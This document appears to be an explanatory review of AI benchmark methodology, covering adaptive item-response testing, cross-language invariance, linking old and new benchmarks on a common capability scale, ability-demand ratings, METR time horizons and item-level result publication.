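Fifty adaptively chosen questions gave a slightly lower rank error than 500 random ones, and the scores moved over a third less. On MMLU, the adaptive method did better with a fiftieth of the questions. The improvement in rank error came mostly from scoring by estimated ability instead of accuracy. With 100 random questions, that change alone cut the rank error from 16.9 to 10.6. It reduced the movement in scores only from 19.8 to 17.8, so the steadier scores came mostly from choosing the questions adaptively.

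Hofmann and colleagues call the rank error a measure of validity, but agreement between two benchmarks is only weak evidence of validity. The evidence that the method avoids faulty questions is better. Random sets of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, while adaptive sets contained 0.01. Mislabelled questions tend to have low discrimination, so the program seldom picks them.

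Adaptive testing can also keep an old test useful for longer. During the last 30% of training, one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag questions showed no consistent improvement, but its estimated ability kept rising. The benchmark still contained questions hard enough to show progress, but the easy ones had hidden it. A fixed set of hard questions was less useful for these models than adaptive selection. A hard version of MMLU with 1,848 questions had a rank error of 14.5, compared with 8.3 for the same number of questions chosen adaptively.

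The method cannot help if every question in the pool is too easy. It also works less well for models much stronger than the 102 used to calibrate it. The program assigns the same maximum difficulty to every question that none of those models could answer. A stronger model soon reaches these questions, and the program can't rank them by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the difficulty estimates regularly with results from new models.

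### Whether a question's difficulty carries over

An adaptive test compares models that answered different questions, so it depends on measurement invariance, meaning that the difficulty and discrimination estimated from one group of models must also hold for the next. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, November 2026) examined a related problem, whether these values hold when questions are translated. The study tested about 100 models on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and on a selection of MMLU questions in seven languages.

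They estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination separately in each language. For a typical pair of languages, the rank correlation between difficulties was a little under 0.5 on both tests, and the correlation between discriminations was only about 0.1. After allowing for some languages being harder overall, they found that 48.3% of the MGSM questions and 31.8% of the MMLU questions were significantly easier or harder than in English. For such a question, the shift changed the chance of a right answer by about 38 percentage points.

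This is a reason for caution in adaptive testing, because discrimination carried over worst and the information in a question rises with the square of its discrimination. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard also used results in one language to pick the most informative half of the MMLU questions, then ranked models on those questions in another language. The correlation with the full ranking was 0.88 when they used the simplest theory, in which questions differ only in difficulty, and 0.78 when they also used discrimination. On MGSM, the choice of theory made little difference.

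The study shows that a question's measured properties depend on the conditions of the test, so a tester who reuses those measurements should first check them on some of the new models. It doesn't show that an old question's difficulty changes for larger models, because it compared languages rather than generations of models, and all the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

### Joining old and new tests on one scale

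Developers rarely run new models on old tests, or old models on new ones. Ho and colleagues compare such models through others that took both tests. Their formula for the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in item response theory. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they give WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

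In a simplified example, the old test is WinoGrande and both tests have a slope of 1. Only the middle model has scores on both.

| Model | Score on old test | Score on new test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Large | not tested | 73% | 4 |

The small model's 50% on the old test means that its capability equals that test's difficulty, 0. The middle model's 88% on the same test puts it 2 units higher, at 2. Its 27% on the new test puts it 1 unit below that test's difficulty, which must therefore be 3. The large model's 73% on the new test puts it 1 unit above 3, at 4. The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 98% for the large model on the old test and 5% for the small one on the new test. In practice, one model that took both tests isn't enough, because it can't determine both the difficulty and the slope of the new test.

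The link between an old test and a new one is unreliable when the models that took both score near the old test's ceiling. A score of 96% on WinoGrande corresponds to a capability of 3.2, and 98% to 3.9. A few mistakes in the answer key could cause a two-point error, which would shift the new test, and every model tested only on it, by 0.7 units. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year, so this error would equal more than a year of progress.

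A larger problem arises if the tests measure different abilities. Suppose the old test measures reading, the new one measures programming, and the middle model is unusually good at programming. It has a capability of 2 in reading but 4 in programming, so it scores 73% on the new test instead of 27%. The formula has only one capability per model, so it gives the new test a difficulty of 1 instead of 3. The large model's capability then comes out as 2 instead of 4, although neither its answers nor the new test has changed. Giving both tests to more models would help if those models had different strengths, but not if newer models in general had improved more at programming than at reading.

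Ho and colleagues applied the method to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The fitted scale accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, so a single capability works fairly well as a summary. But its errors followed a pattern on some tests. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses pictures, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

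A common scale lets researchers follow progress after individual tests have saturated, but it inherits the faults of those tests. If a model memorised a benchmark, its inflated score still counts as capability on the scale. Ho and colleagues also think they have overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models yet do well on them. They used each benchmark's average score, since many benchmarks have no published results for individual questions. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would therefore double its influence on the scale.

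### Rating what a question requires

In item response theory, a question is hard if most models get it wrong, so its difficulty depends on which models took the test. Zhou and colleagues instead rate the question itself, using 18 scales they wrote for what a question can require. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much material it contains, which can also make it harder. Ratings run from 0 to "5 or above", and each level has a description and examples. A question that requires recognizing that somebody is wrong about where an object is might rate 4 for social understanding and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

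A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on each of the 18 scales. Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models from three families. For each scale, they plotted how each model's success changed with the level required, and used the curve to estimate the model's ability. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that requires 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. An average score, such as DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition, doesn't show whether the model will solve a particular problem.

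Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program to predict from the ratings whether a model would answer a question correctly. The program was more accurate than predictors based on the question's text, especially on tasks and benchmarks it had not been trained on. The comparison on new tasks is the most relevant one for a general-purpose model, because users constantly give it tasks that nobody has tested.

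Their results also suggest that larger models do not improve equally at everything. Knowledge depended mostly on model size, while quantitative and logical reasoning improved in models that write out long chains of reasoning. The ratings showed that many benchmarks did not fit their stated purpose well. Some had no questions at certain levels of the ability they were meant to measure, and some also required other abilities. Researchers could check an old test for these faults without running any models on it.

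The ratings describe demands in terms that people understand, but a model may not meet those demands the way a person would. It could answer a question rated 4 for reasoning by using a shortcut. The scale for unusual questions is meant to help with memorised answers, but a rater can't know exactly what was in a model's training data. Zhou and colleagues designed the scales to have no upper limit, but the current descriptions put everything from level 5 upwards in one group. If models mastered most questions in that group, someone would have to write descriptions of higher levels.

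### Measuring ability by the length of a task

The research organisation METR measures AI ability in hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to complete tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR calculated it from 228 tasks, mostly in software. Engineers attempted each task, typically about four times in all, and METR averaged the times of the successful attempts. Models then attempted the same tasks, and METR fitted a curve to each model's results:

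ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β·log₂(*t*),

where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time. The horizon is the time at which *p* is one half, or 2^(α/β). If a model has a horizon of one hour and β is 0.5, it completes 27% of four-hour tasks. Someone who needed it to succeed 80% of the time could give it tasks of only about nine minutes.

Ho and colleagues note that METR's 2025 data suggested time horizons began doubling every four months during 2024, instead of every seven. In January 2026, the podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026) quoted a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added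 much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and showed that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

Time is easier to interpret than Ho and colleagues' units, but the method assumes that each doubling of human time makes tasks harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's results for 26 models by allowing the increase to vary, and their version predicted held-out results better. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so the first gains after GPT-4 may look larger than they were. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

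The human times are uncertain too. METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. We would expect this if the errors are similar for short and long tasks, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change their doubling time. But the doubling time could be wrong if METR gave the longer tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

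In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) warned in April that METR's chart "might be obsolete soon", and METR stopped adding to the original version in May. Kinniment and colleagues also conclude that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. Time is one difficulty, since four attempts at a single 30-hour task would take 120 hours of skilled work.

Success is also harder to measure on tasks that have no automatic check. Newsroom America describes two such tasks, both of which depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long horizon on checkable tasks is therefore poor evidence that a model can do equally long research that requires judgement.

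### Publishing individual results and defining ability

Most of these methods need, or at least benefit from, records of which questions each model answered correctly. In *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call on researchers to publish these records and introduce OpenEval, a growing public collection of them. They point out that average scores on MMLU have risen over time, but an average can't show how much of the rise comes from better models and how much from leaked questions, or which questions the test makers should remove.

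With results for each question, a test maker could look for questions that strong models fail and weak ones pass, which often have wrong answer keys. A question that suddenly becomes much easier than others of similar difficulty may have leaked. Researchers could also measure how much two models' errors overlap to find out whether a filter based on one model was unfair to the other. If publishing the questions could put them in training data, a test maker can publish the results with each question identified only by number. Outsiders can then still run the statistical checks, but they can't read a question to find out why its results are odd.

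Jo and Wilson argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2026) that every score depends on a theory of ability, usually an unstated one. More data does not settle what a score should mean. Average accuracy treats all questions as equally informative, while item response theory gives more credit for success on hard questions. Other theories break ability down into skills. Under these theories, 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction, so a model that lacks either should get it right only by luck or a shortcut.

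Jo and Wilson applied four theories to the answers of seven open models on eight tasks. Average accuracy and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one Qwen model that was equally accurate on two tasks had a lower estimated ability on one because that task's questions were easier. The two theories based on skills differed more. One attributed poor answers about film recommendations to weak social reasoning. The other included world knowledge as a separate skill, attributed much of the failure to a lack of it, and gave markedly higher estimates of social reasoning.

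Jo and Wilson recommend that testers state what a higher score is supposed to mean, which skills the tasks require, and which conditions they varied or kept fixed. Where possible, testers should also check whether another reasonable theory leads to the same conclusion. Some developers may object that a benchmark only has to help them improve a model quickly. Jo and Wilson accept that use, but think the assumptions need to be explicit once people cite the scores as evidence of scientific progress.

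Stating the theory first would be particularly useful for comparing small models with large ones. A researcher who compares a fine-tuned BERT with a prompted model on MNLI has to decide whether "ability" means performance with or without training on the task. Only the first definition allows the comparison, because BERT can't give answers without fine-tuning.
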